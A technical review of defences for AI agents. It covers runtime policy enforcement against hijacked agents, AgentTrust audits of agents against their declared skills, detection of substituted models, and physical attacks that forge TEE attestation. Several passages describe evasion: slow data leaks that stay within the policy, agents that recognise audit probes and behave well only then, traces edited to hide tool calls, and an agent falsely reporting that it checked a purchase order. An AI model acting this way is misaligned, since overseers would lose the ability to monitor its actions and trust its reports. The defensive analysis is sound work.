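According to the AEGIS paper, the system is meant to contain a hijacked agent, since nobody can prevent every injection. Where even a short delay in detection is unacceptable, the paper suggests shorter monitoring intervals or inline enforcement for selected resources, where each request is checked before it takes effect. Omega's policy engine checks tool calls this way. An inline check suits payments better, because a payment can wait a moment and may be impossible to recover. AEGIS's periodic monitoring would be more useful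 for actions that each do limited harm, such as reading many files one after another.

### Harm within the rules

Li and colleagues describe their constraints as resistant to evasion, because disguising a forbidden action does not make it permitted. This is true of actions that the profile forbids and the monitoring can detect. However, every attack they tested broke at least one rule. They did not test an attacker who knew the profile and tried to stay within it.

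Such an attacker could leak data through the model service, because the agent has to send data there to do its work and AEGIS can observe the destination and the number of bytes but not the content. A hijacked invoice agent might add one supplier's bank details to each request and stay below its volume limit. The attacker would still need a way to collect the data, such as an account with the same service. In the test of legitimate workflows, AEGIS correctly allowed an agent to send reports to a model service until it was near its limit. A slow leak of the same size to the same service would look identical in the evidence.

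The researchers regard such gaps as faults in the profile, not the verifier, and advise human review of profiles where the stakes are high. They also argue that a defence should check whether the agent should have read the data at all, instead of inspecting what it sends. This works for a genetics agent that opens another project's files. It helps less with the invoice agent, which has to read suppliers' account numbers every day.

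System calls also reveal little about what an action means. The kernel can record that the agent sent 500 bytes to the bank, but it can't see the amount or the payee because the agent has already encrypted them. A payment to a supplier and a payment to a fraudster at the same bank would produce the same evidence. The six monitored calls don't cover some actions, such as deleting or renaming a file.

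#### The attack that needed pattern matching

One ablation result counts against the claim that constraints are enough. AEGIS missed the supply-chain attack, which the researchers had crafted for this test, when its search for known injection text was switched off. The search, which is off by default, looks for hidden instructions and encoded commands in tools' outputs and in messages between agents. Li and colleagues criticise this method elsewhere in the paper because attackers can avoid known patterns by changing their wording.

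The paper presents the pattern search as an optional extra for sites that want maximum coverage, and the constraints as the main security boundary. The tests on the real server partly support this, since the supply-chain attack there also opened a sensitive file and broke the rules on outgoing data. But an attacker who reworded the crafted version would probably get past both the pattern search and the constraints.

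### Rules about order, authority and origin

More expressive policies can close some of these gaps. A rule that examines one request at a time cannot require the invoice agent to look up a purchase order before it pays. *VIGIL* (2026) introduces a policy language for rules that apply to the whole run. These rules can require one action to come before another, or prohibit the flow of data from one source to a particular destination. When a run breaks a rule, an automated logic solver identifies the tool call responsible.

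*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) checks who authorised an action and where its data came from. The paper describes an agent that follows a maintenance guide and copies a "deployment check" value from a local file into a public internet address record. The value is the server's password, so whoever controls the address can read it. Reading the file and updating the record are each routine, but together they expose the password.

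In AGATE, a manager's approval applies to one exact set of arguments, expires, and permits a limited number of uses. If the manager approved €18,400 to one account, the agent could not use that approval for another account. An operator can also set a cumulative limit, which would catch the five payments of €18,000. AGATE tracks data by comparing outgoing text with fragments of text that the agent has read. In the researchers' tests, rewriting a parameter was enough to get past this comparison. AGATE also denied at least one action in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios.

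In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby and Gordon (2026) present a programming language for agents that labels every value with its source instead of comparing text. The label follows the value through each step of the computation, so rewording a stolen password would not remove its label. They prove that, within the language, data with one label cannot influence results that the policy keeps separate from it, apart from explicit exceptions.

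The exceptions are the difficult part in practice. Garby and Gordon observe that existing systems make exceptions hard to audit, and that tracking is easy to get wrong where data enters or leaves. The invoice agent needs an exception because a supplier's account number may arrive in an untrusted email, and the agent must still use it to send the payment. The safest rule would be to allow only account numbers that an employee has confirmed through another channel.

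Operators also have to decide how much a single violation proves. AEGIS turns each verdict into a fixed response, but *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats an anomalous action as candidate evidence. The action does not by itself prove that the agent has failed, and the agent does not automatically lose its authority. This would reduce the disruption from false alarms but give a hijacked agent more time to act. Operators have no reason to wait for a second violation of an exact rule, such as a €20,000 limit. An unusual pattern of file accesses is weaker evidence, and slowing the agent while someone investigates may be better than ending its job.

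### AgentTrust: testing an agent against its own description

One possible source for a policy is the agent's published description of itself. When agents delegate work to each other, they often choose partners by reading an agent card, a structured list of an agent's skills. The delegation process does not check that the card is accurate. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) introduces AgentTrust, an open-source program that tests agents against their cards. It is separate from the similarly named AgenTrust, which documents cMCP.

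AgentTrust reads an agent's card and generates three kinds of test messages, or probes. Red Hat gives the example of an agent that, according to its card, provides current weather conditions.

- **In scope:** "What's the weather in Paris?"
- **Out of scope:** a request to schedule a meeting.
- **Near miss:** a question about how much snow Boston had last winter, which uses the vocabulary of weather but asks for historical data.

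For the invoice agent, a near miss might be a request to change a supplier's bank details. According to Red Hat, violations cluster in this category.

In a black-box test, AgentTrust gets only the agent's replies, and a language model scores each one from 0 to 1 for compliance. In a white-box test, AgentTrust also reads traces, which record the tools the agent called. It first learns which tools the agent normally uses for in-scope probes, then looks for departures from that pattern. As a second check, a language model judges whether each of those tools fits a skill on the card.

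AgentTrust can override the score for a reply's text based on the traces. If the agent uses a declared tool on an out-of-scope request, AgentTrust halves the score for that reply. If the agent answers an in-scope question without calling its usual tool, the reply scores zero. One call to an undeclared tool reduces the agent's entire trust score to zero. AgentTrust ignores failed tool calls, because they may be caused by a fault in the service behind the tool.

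White-box access makes a large difference because an agent's reply may not show what the agent did. Red Hat describes an agent that politely refuses an out-of-scope request after calling an undeclared tool. A black-box test would give the refusal a high score. Similarly, the invoice agent might report that an invoice matches its purchase order without having opened the database, and only the trace would show that it skipped this step.

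Red Hat explains how the method works but gives no detection or false-alarm rates. It also acknowledges that a language model judging another may share its weaknesses, and that a hostile agent could write replies to suit the judge's known biases. AgentTrust currently tests single exchanges, so it would miss an attack that develops over several messages. It also has difficulty with agents that have dozens of tools, because the probes may not exercise all the legitimate ones.

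The tests check whether an agent exceeds its declared skills, so they can miss harm done within those skills, such as an invoice-paying agent paying a fraudulent invoice. A dishonest developer might also program the agent to recognise the probes and behave well until they stop, or might delete calls from the traces if the developer runs the tracing software. AgentTrust audits agents after the fact and doesn't block any actions, though Red Hat calls runtime enforcement the natural next step.

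## Identifying a remote model without access to its hardware

Red Hat's probes test whether an agent keeps to its declared skills, but they do not identify the model it uses. If the invoice agent sends each invoice to a language model at another company, the agent's quote does not identify that model either.

The provider could itself supply evidence of which model produced a response. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes that the provider sign every response together with a hash of the weights and, optionally, a hash of the request. Another signed record would link the signing key to the weights and to a hardware quote. The quote is essential because a provider that holds the key could otherwise sign the output of any model. According to Sharif, no production system signed each response in a way that tied it to a model version and its training data.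 The proposal was an individual IETF draft that expired on 2 October 2026. Without such evidence, a customer has to judge the model from its answers.

### How a provider or relay could substitute another model

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) defines model substitution as advertising one model and answering, intentionally or not, with another. The substitute may be a smaller model from the same family, a model from a different family, or a fine-tuned variant. A provider can also quantize the advertised model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. In each case the invoice agent would still receive a well-formed answer, and the company might not notice the change until the model misread an invoice.

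Many customers reach a model through a relay, a company that resells access and decides where to forward each request. *KBF* (2026) points out that a relay can charge for an expensive model, forward requests to a cheaper one and keep the difference. It can also do this for only a small share of requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) treats this as the hard case for an auditor, because the provider saves money while most responses still come from the model the customer paid for.

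Some relays appear to substitute models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 unofficial relays in the code behind 187 academic papers and tested 24 endpoints at three of them. Eleven endpoints failed a fingerprint check, and another three differed substantially from the official service. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the relays. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint supports a claim about a model's identity but does not prove it. Individuals who do not clearly identify themselves run 15 of the 17 relays, so these results are weak evidence about established providers.

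Honest providers also differ from each other. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation of companies serving the open-weight model Kimi K2, in which some vendors' tool calls were only 61 to 72% similar to a reference version. It also mentions a bug that degraded Anthropic's service for weeks before anyone detected it. An auditor who finds a difference therefore has evidence that something is wrong, but not necessarily that the provider committed fraud.

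### Rerunning requests on the declared model

In a replay check, an auditor reruns a sample of past requests on the declared model and compares the results with the provider's responses. The auditor can do this on their own hardware if the weights are public, but otherwise has to send the requests to the developer's official service. Comparing against that service can expose a dishonest relay, but not a developer that substitutes a model on the service itself.

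The outputs may differ even if everyone is honest. Processors round the result of each addition, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 gives 1.00, but 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) gives 1.01. The order depends on the GPU, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. If two possible next tokens have almost the same score, rounding can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the response then continues from a different token. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters produced 80 different outputs when given the same input 1,000 times, even though the software always chose the highest-scoring token.

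Their method, Token-DiFR, avoids this problem by checking one token at a time.

1. The provider and the auditor use the same random seed. The seed fixes the random numbers that the software adds to the tokens' scores before it picks one.
2. The auditor feeds the request and the provider's complete response into the declared model. The model scores each position on the basis of the provider's own preceding tokens, so an early difference does not affect the later comparisons.
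3. The auditor adds the random numbers and finds the token that the declared model would have picked.
4. The auditor calculates how far the provider's token falls short of that one:

δ = (ℓ[t̂] + T·g[t̂]) − (ℓ[t*] + T·g[t*])

Here t̂ is the auditor's token, t* is the provider's, ℓ is the model's score, g is the random number and T is the temperature, which sets how much the randomness counts. Suppose the auditor's token scores 7.31 in total. If the provider's token scores 7.29, the gap is 0.02, which rounding could explain. A score of 4.10 would leave a gap of 3.21, which is almost certainly too large to be explained by rounding.

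The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens and flags the provider if the average exceeds a threshold. Karvonen and colleagues set the threshold by running the declared model honestly on several hardware configurations and measuring how much the results varied. They measured detection at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between provider and auditor. The method separated 4-bit quantization from honest runs almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Smaller changes, such as storing the model's working memory in 8 bits, took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. If a payment order is 60 tokens long, an auditor would need about five orders to detect the 4-bit model, and more if the provider used that model for only some orders.

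A threshold that allows more honest variation also allows more cheating. For one Qwen model, honest results varied so much between types of GPU that the method could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. It could reliably detect the change when the auditor used the same hardware and software as the provider. Special software can remove most of the variation on fixed hardware, and the auditor could then require an exact match.

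The shared seed makes Token-DiFR harder to cheat. A simpler check measures only how probable the provider's tokens are, on average, under the declared model. Karvonen and colleagues defeated this simpler check by adjusting a quantized model's temperature until its average matched the genuine model's, but the same adjustment did not defeat Token-DiFR.

### Governing Dynamic Capabilities: manifest, replay and ledger

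*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) combines replay with a manifest and a ledger. The manifest is part of a certificate that names the agent's model and contains a hash of its tools. If the tools change, the agent loses access until someone issues a new certificate. The ledger is a hash-chained log in which the sender and receiver both sign a hash of each message. The sender's signature supports the replay check by preventing a compromised agent from later inventing an input that would explain its output.

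Zhou tested seven attacks on a research assistant made up of several agents that called Anthropic's Claude models.

| Attack | Layer that detected it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An agent gains a new tool | Manifest | The tool was not on the list |
| An agent uses a different model | Manifest | The model's name did not match the certificate |
| An agent delegates without authority | Manifest | There was no valid chain of certificates |
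| An attacker replaces a tool's code | Manifest | The hash did not match |
| An agent delegates too many times | Manifest | The chain exceeded its limit |
| An attacker edits the log | Ledger | The hash chain broke |
| An agent returns an attacker's text as the model's output | Replay | The rerun gave a different output |

Only the last attack needed replay. The manifest detected the model substitution because the agent's certificate named Claude Sonnet 4 while the agent visibly called Claude Haiku 4.5. A relay that accepted requests for Sonnet 4 and secretly answered with a cheaper model would pass this check.

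The replay test was also easy. Zhou measures similarity as the share of character positions where two outputs match. The attacker's text scored 0.00 against a threshold of 0.85, but a similar model's answer would have scored higher.

The choice of threshold is a serious weakness. In a separate experiment, Zhou sent each of 100 prompts to nine models ten times at temperature zero. The average similarity between a model's answers and its own earlier ones was 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.823 for Claude Sonnet 4, and only 0.169 for Kimi K2.5. Between different models, it was 0.114. A threshold of 0.85 would therefore reject some honest answers from Sonnet 4. For prose, Zhou suggests a threshold of 0.10, which many substitutes would pass. Even with the best single threshold for all nine models, the false-alarm and miss rates for one comparison add up to about 43%. Zhou proposes flagging an answer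 if any of four similarity measures is too low, but each additional measure can add false alarms.

Replay did better against models with backdoors. Zhou trained backdoors into three open-weight models, and replay had a detection rate of at least 90% in every configuration. The training had greatly changed the models' ordinary answers, whose average similarity to the originals was only 0.057. Zhou leaves open whether replay would catch a more carefully hidden backdoor. The auditor needs a clean copy of the model to compare against.

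If a substitute passes n randomly chosen checks, the share of requests on which it would fail is, with confidence 1 − α, at most:

ε = 1 − α^(1/n)

For 200 checks and 99% confidence, the bound is 2.3%. It assumes that the provider treats the checked requests like any others, and an answer counts as a failure only if its similarity score falls below the threshold.

Replay also has to cover every agent in a chain. Suppose another agent extracts the account number from an email and passes it to the invoice agent. Rerunning the invoice agent's model would show that it processed the number correctly, but not that the first agent used its declared model to extract it.

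The three layers added about 10 milliseconds to a run of about 60 seconds, not counting the rerun of the model. In Zhou's design, that rerun takes roughly as much compute as generating the original answer. Token-DiFR needs less compute because a model can typically process existing text three to five times faster than it can generate new text.

### Recognising a model by its behaviour

A behavioural fingerprint requires neither the weights nor a shared seed. The auditor gives the remote model selected tasks and compares its behaviour with records from known models. *KBF* uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, including some that the model consistently gets wrong. It detected all 155 substitutions in its tests and raised no false alarms in 16 honest comparisons. With so few honest comparisons, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence.

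For an agent, the auditor can also observe the model's actions. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces LIDAR, which does this for coding agents. The auditor runs the harness on their own computer, connects it to the remote model and sets three small programming tasks, each in two versions.

| Task | Ordinary version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug | No instruction to test the result | An instruction to run the tests before finishing |
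| Run the tests, then fix a bug | The first test run works normally | The first test run fails with a temporary error |
| Change a function to match a specification | The tests agree with the specification | One test contradicts the specification |

The six runs make up one sample. LIDAR reduces each sample to 272 measurements, such as whether the model tested the code after its last edit or looked for the cause of an error before trying again. It then finds the known model whose reference samples match it most closely. Wang and colleagues collected 15 reference samples for each of 24 models in each of three harnesses.

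| Harness | Correct model named, with all 24 known | Known model correctly identified and accepted | Unknown model accepted as a known one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 91.39% | 75.83% | 15.00% |
| OpenHands | 98.89% | 70.83% | 11.67% |
| mini-swe-agent | 96.30% | 72.96% | 12.33% |

The first column of results assumes that the remote model is one of the 24. An auditor usually cannot assume this, so the other two columns are more realistic. They come from a test with 16 known models, in which LIDAR could also label a sample "unknown". It failed to confirm a known model in 24 to 29% of samples, and an honest provider would face the same risk in each audit. It accepted 12 to 15% of samples from unknown models as known. Some of these errors would still expose a dishonest provider, because LIDAR might match the substitute to a model other than the advertised one. A stricter setting reduced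 false acceptances to 2.5%, but LIDAR then confirmed only 58.75% of samples from known models. The test used only four unknown models, so rates for other substitutes could be quite different.

Wang and colleagues tested only coding agents in known harnesses. An auditor of the invoice agent would need new reference samples and new tasks, perhaps including one in which the mailbox reader fails once.

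#### Honest answers for the auditor only

A provider could behave well only during the audit, like a developer whose agent recognises Red Hat's probes. LIDAR's tasks are public, and one always asks the model to fix the function "is_blank" in the file "textutil.py". The provider could send any request with these names to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Wang and colleagues found that hiding the model's identity and reformatting its final answers had little effect on LIDAR, but they state that these tests do not show that LIDAR resists selective routing or deliberate imitation.

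At least some fingerprints can be imitated. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites GhostPrint, an attack that fine-tunes a weaker model to pass a fingerprint check. Models from the same family are also hard to tell apart, and *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that a provider can hide the differences between them by using prompts or editing responses.

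An auditor can make test tasks harder for the provider to recognise by changing the names and wording each time. With replay, the auditor can instead choose from ordinary requests that the provider has already answered. The provider then cannot reserve the genuine model for audits, because any request might later be checked.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone performed a calculation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. To use one for a language model, the provider publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them without disclosing them. After each answer, the provider generates a proof that the committed weights produced that answer from the customer's prompt. The customer can check the proof without having the weights or trusting the provider's hardware.

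Such a proof would stop a provider from secretly replacing the committed model, even for a single request. It does not show that the committed model is the one advertised. The proof would still be valid if hidden instructions in an invoice had caused the model to choose a fraudster's account.

These proofs are still too slow for most uses. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), *zkLLM*, a system from 2024, took 388.3 seconds to prove an inference by the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and the customer needed 2.36 seconds to check the result. For the 13-billion-parameter version, Karvonen and colleagues report 803 seconds for each pass through the model, plus 986 seconds for the commitment. A model normally makes one pass for every token it generates, so proving a 50-token payment order token by token would take about 11 hours. Zhou reports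 about 120 seconds per proof for another system, BAID, with a 7-billion-parameter model. These figures are not directly comparable because the set-ups differ.

More recent work suggests that generating proofs is getting faster. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) took 130.6 seconds to generate a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model and a 512-token test, excluding the time to commit to the weights. It proves facts about a model's training, not about an answer to a customer, so this figure is only a rough guide to how long proving inference would take.

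Faster methods prove less. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the provider commits to the model's intermediate values and reveals only those on one path through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes 12.44. The method's security depends on the assumption that different models produce distinguishable values, which the paper supports with experiments. Zhou's proof takes 174 milliseconds for outputs of about 1,000 characters, but it covers only the comparison of two outputs, so the customer has to trust whoever reran the model.

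### Comparison with hardware attestation

The table compares these methods with running the model in a TEE and having the provider send a quote. The figure for the TEE's overhead comes from the tests of Omega described earlier.

| Method | Who or what the customer must trust | What a successful check establishes | Cost | Attacker it fails against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The auditor and the source of the declared model | The sampled answers are close to those of the declared model | Up to one extra run of the model per sampled answer | A provider whose substitute stays within the threshold, or who uses it too rarely for the sample to reveal |
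| Behavioural fingerprint | The auditor and the source of the reference samples | The service behaved like the declared model during the audit | For LIDAR, 90 runs per model and harness to build a reference, then six per sample | A provider who recognises the audit or imitates the declared model |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography and whoever vouches for the commitment | The committed weights produced this output from this input | Minutes to hours per answer with 7 to 13 billion parameters | A developer who commits to a bad model |
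| Hardware attestation | The chip maker, the measured software and the source of the reference values | A genuine protected machine loaded the expected weights | 15.6 seconds to attest the model, and a 7% slowdown compared with ordinary virtual machines | Someone who obtains the attestation key |

The company's best option depends on whom it suspects. If the invoice agent uses an open-weight model, an auditor can replay a random sample of past payment orders, although this would reveal a substitution only after the bank had paid. If the agent reaches a closed model through a relay, the auditor can compare the relay with the developer's official service. If the company suspects the developer, it has no independent copy of the model to compare against, so the developer would have to provide hardware attestation or zero-knowledge proofs. Either could show that the same weights answered every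 request, but the company would still have to trust the developer about which weights belong to the advertised model.

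## Physical attacks that forge attestation

Anyone who obtains an attestation key can defeat hardware attestation without touching the agent. WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, three attacks disclosed in autumn 2025, extract secrets from protected server memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. WireTap and TEE.fail recovered signing keys from Intel's attestation system and forged quotes that passed standard verification.

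The connection between a processor and its memory was already a known weak point. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker could work out which parts of memory a protected program was using, because the addresses travelled unencrypted. But the equipment seemed expensive. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) cites an earlier figure of about $170,000, and reports that services built on TEEs often dismissed physical attacks as possible only in a well-equipped laboratory.

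### Two gaps in memory encryption

Data travels between a server's processor and its separate memory chips over a set of wires called the memory bus. The processor encrypts protected data before sending it, so a device inserted in the bus can read only ciphertext. An attacker can still exploit such a device in two ways.

One is that the encryption is deterministic. The ciphertext depends on three things:

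ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

As *TEE Anchor* explains, the same data at the same address gives the same ciphertext until the key changes. Suppose one address holds the invoice agent's latest decision, where "pay" encrypts to 61 and "refuse" to 34. Someone who records 61, 61, 34, 61 can tell that the third decision was different. If they sent the first invoice and know that the agent paid it, they can read all four decisions without the key. Intel similarly describes WireTap as building a dictionary that translates ciphertext back into data. This works when the data can take only a few values, as in some steps of calculating a digital signature.

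The other gap is that the processor cannot be sure it reads back what it last wrote. Current server TEEs do not fully protect against a device that misdirects data or returns an old copy. If the agent replaces "pay" with "refuse" and the new value never reaches memory, the processor will later read "pay", which still decrypts normally.

Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers protected against both problems. It encrypted data differently on each write and checked for altered or outdated data. But according to Chuang and colleagues, it supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory, and Intel gave up these protections to support a terabyte on servers. A confidential virtual machine that holds a large language model needs far more than 512 megabytes.

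### What the researchers recovered

The table includes DDRop, a related attack that researchers disclosed in September 2026. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory.

| Attack | Systems affected | Reported cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | A signing key and forged SGX quotes |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Under €50 | On Intel, the ability to read and change protected memory |
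| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | An Intel key that certifies attestation keys, forged SGX and TDX quotes, and an application's signing keys on AMD |
| DDRop | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under $200 | Control of TDX virtual machines and forged TDX attestation, with a more limited effect on AMD |

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed **WireTap**. They extracted cryptographic keys directly from memory traffic, as Underhill (2025) reported in *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by someone at Ritual, a company building a blockchain on TEEs, puts the time needed at under 45 minutes. Quotes they forged passed Intel's own verification library. The researchers used one to join the test network of Secret, a blockchain for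 confidential applications, and received a secret that the network shares with trusted members.

**Battering RAM**, developed at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, interferes with traffic as well as reading it, whereas WireTap only reads it. Members of the same team published BadRAM in 2024, and Intel and AMD responded with firmware defences. The new attack defeats those defences, according to an abstract published by TU Graz for a talk by Jo Van Bulck, one of the researchers. KU Leuven says the attack requires limited physical access to the server's motherboard. SecurityWeek reports that the device it uses can stay in place without attracting attention.

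**TEE.fail** extended WireTap to newer servers. Chuang and colleagues calculated Intel's Provisioning Certification Key from a single signing operation. A processor uses this private key to certify the attestation keys that sign its quotes, so the researchers could certify their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX quote they liked.

The machine had Intel's "UpToDate" status, meaning its firmware and security patches were current. A bank that accepts only fully patched machines would therefore have accepted the forgery. The Ritual essay reports that the attack took about 15 minutes and one forged quote contained nonsensical measurements but still verified at the highest trust level.

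On AMD, TEE.fail recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, running inside a confidential virtual machine. The keys belonged to an application and were not AMD's attestation keys. *TEE Anchor* attributes the difference to SGX and TDX holding their attestation keys in main memory. But an invoice agent on an AMD machine still keeps its bank credentials in memory, and an attacker who stole them would not need to forge a quote to use them.

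Physical attacks can do more than read ciphertext. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) made a server keep using old data and were able to switch a TDX virtual machine into debug mode. They could also forge the attestation report, so the quote's debug flag would not necessarily reveal the change. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, the attacker needs software control of the server and brief physical access. The server's owner normally has both.

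### A forged quote for the invoice agent

Suppose the invoice agent's developer wants to run a version without the check on changed bank details. The developer buys a genuine Intel server, extracts its certification key, and runs the altered agent on an unprotected machine. In the earlier examples, the approved software produced a register value of 34, the altered machine's public key was 77, and the bank's nonce was 31.

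1. The altered agent opens a connection to the bank with the key 77 and receives the nonce.
2. The developer's software writes a quote with the register value 34 and the report data H(3177) = 73, although nobody has measured anything.
3. It signs the quote with an attestation key that it has certified with the stolen key.
4. The verifier follows the certificates to Intel's root key, finds the expected measurements, and returns a positive result.

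Channel binding does not help here, because the developer chooses both the measurements and the report data. An exporter does not help either, because the altered agent is a genuine endpoint of the connection and can compute the correct value.

Other evidence that depends on the quote fails too. A forger can claim that a gateway's signing key is inside a TEE when it is on a laptop, then rewrite the signed log. A service that releases the decryption key for a model's weights after successful attestation could send that key to an unprotected machine. A forged quote doesn't affect rules that the bank enforces itself, such as refusing payments above €20,000.

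Forging quotes also does not give the attacker control of honest machines. A thief with only the certification key from an unrelated server cannot decrypt the real invoice agent's memory or use its bank credentials. The thief would have to persuade the company to send its invoices to the wrong machine, or steal the credentials separately. The dishonest developer does not need to do either, because the company already sends its invoices to the developer's service.

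#### Passing the check on the graphics processor

Breaking TDX attestation also undermines attestation of the GPU that runs the model. Chuang and colleagues tested this on dstack, Phala's toolkit for running applications in TDX. They could present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as if it described their own. They then ran a coding notebook and a front end for a language model without any TEE protection while still passing NVIDIA's attestation.

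This attack did not require a key from the GPU. It used genuine GPU evidence but forged the evidence linking the GPU to the rest of the machine. In a design such as Omega, someone who can forge the processor's report can insert the hash of any GPU report they have. For the invoice agent, the bank might see a valid report from an H100 while the model was running on a cheap card in the developer's office.

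### Are physical attacks in scope?

Intel and AMD do not deny the findings. Intel says that when an attacker has physical access, its server memory encryption offers only limited confidentiality and no protection against altered or replayed data. It says it published this limit in 2021, and it does not plan to assign the WireTap and Battering RAM attacks a CVE, the standard identifier for a vulnerability. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on newer processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also calls physical attacks out of scope and says AMD plans no mitigations.

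*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on that technology, defends this boundary. It includes the hardware's host among the parties a user must trust, at least not to attack the chip physically. It argues that the recent attacks "confirm rather than refute" the decision to leave physical attacks out. This argument is fair within limits, since an attack that the specification excludes does not show that the product fails to meet it.

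Chuang and colleagues object that many services use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator. Blockchain networks are the clearest case, because many admitted any machine that presented a valid quote, regardless of its location. They demonstrated the problem on BuilderNet, which uses TDX to protect the people and programs that assemble blocks of Ethereum transactions. A malicious operator could read BuilderNet's secrets and profit by trading ahead of its users without being detected. The test used a non-production instance, but the service handles millions of dollars a month.

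Daniel Genkin, who worked on both WireTap and TEE.fail, made the same complaint in an interview in Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025): "We don't know where the hardware is."

The chip makers and the researchers are right about different customers. A company that rents a confidential virtual machine directly from a large cloud provider knows who has the server. Strangers can't easily reach it, and an employee who tried to attach a device would have to get past guards and access controls. The TEE still protects the company from an intruder in the provider's software, which is a more common worry. The chip makers' boundary is reasonable for this customer. But in a network open to anyone's server, the researchers' objection is decisive, because the machine's owner may be the person the TEE is supposed to restrain.

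If the bank that receives the invoice agent's orders accepts attestation from every genuine Intel processor, an attacker can forge the agent's attestation with a key stolen from any of them, even if the honest agent runs in a guarded data centre. In that respect, the bank resembles the open network. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes the same gap, in which the operator of a service knows where it runs but its customers have no cryptographic way to check.

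Even a large cloud leaves some risk, since according to the interview article it is unclear whether a government could compel a provider to attack its own TEEs. The Ritual essay quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, as rejecting the idea that a TEE removes the need to trust the host. In her view, TEEs are valuable because they make it technically too expensive to force a provider to disclose customers' data. This is a weaker claim than that TEEs protect data from the provider, but it largely holds despite the physical attacks.

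### Proof of Cloud: tying a virtual machine to a data centre

If the reliability of the evidence depends on the machine's location, the bank needs evidence of that location. Rezabek and colleagues propose a design, Data Center Execution Assurance, that produces a "Proof of Cloud" by combining the processor's quote with a report from the machine's Trusted Platform Module (TPM).

1. The cloud provider issues a certificate for the TPM on its machine, which may be a physical chip or a virtual version.
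2. As the virtual machine starts, the TPM and TDX each record measurements of its software.
3. The virtual machine links the two reports, and the verifier compares the measurements they have in common.
4. The verifier follows one chain of certificates to Intel and the other to the cloud provider.

The verifier accepts the machine only if both chains are valid and the reports agree. A developer with a stolen Intel key would also need matching evidence from a TPM that the cloud provider had certified. Rezabek and colleagues prove in a mathematical model that their protocol prevents an attacker from combining a quote from one machine with a TPM report from another.

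This approach requires trusting the data centre, which becomes, in their words, a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party". They argue that a provider would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain by attacking its own hardware. That is plausible when an €18,400 invoice is at stake, but less certain if the potential gain is very large, a government orders the attack, or an employee acts alone.

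The TPM is another component that can fail. *TEE Anchor* points to an earlier attack on TPMs that needed no physical access. It also cites delays of about 300 milliseconds for a report from a virtual TPM and 550 for a physical one, which would hardly matter for invoices. Limited hardware support is a bigger obstacle. Rezabek and colleagues built their prototype only for Intel TDX on Google's cloud, and AMD's SEV-SNP lacks the registers that the design uses for software loaded later.

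#### The alliance with the same name

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a separate project, keeps a shared register of processors and their locations. According to the Ritual essay, only its most basic level was operating, in which people visit and confirm that a particular provider controls a particular processor. The alliance plans to add Rezabek and colleagues' method as a second level and continuous monitoring as a third. *TEE Anchor* reports that each addition to the register needs a majority vote of the members.

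This spreads trust over several organizations, so no single provider can certify itself. But a visit shows only where a processor was that day, and someone has to repeat the work for every new machine. The essay expresses doubt that this approach can scale.

### TEE Anchor: an organization vouches for its processors

*TEE Anchor* does not use the TPM. Every processor with one of the major TEEs has a unique identifier, which appears in its attestation evidence or in the chip maker's certificate. An organization signs a certificate for the identifier of each processor in its own data centre. The bank checks a quote in the usual way, then checks that the organization has certified the processor that produced it.

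Suppose the cloud provider has certified processor 12, and the dishonest developer has extracted the key from processor 85. The forged quote comes with Intel's certificate for the stolen key, and that certificate names processor 85. The developer can't change it, and the cloud provider has never certified processor 85, so the bank refuses the order. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel machines.

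Any organization, including a bank or a small hosting company, can issue such certificates and revoke them without waiting for the chip maker. But a bank that relies on these certificates has to trust the issuer's physical security, its record of which machines it still owns, and its protection of the signing key, since an employee with that key could certify a server at home.

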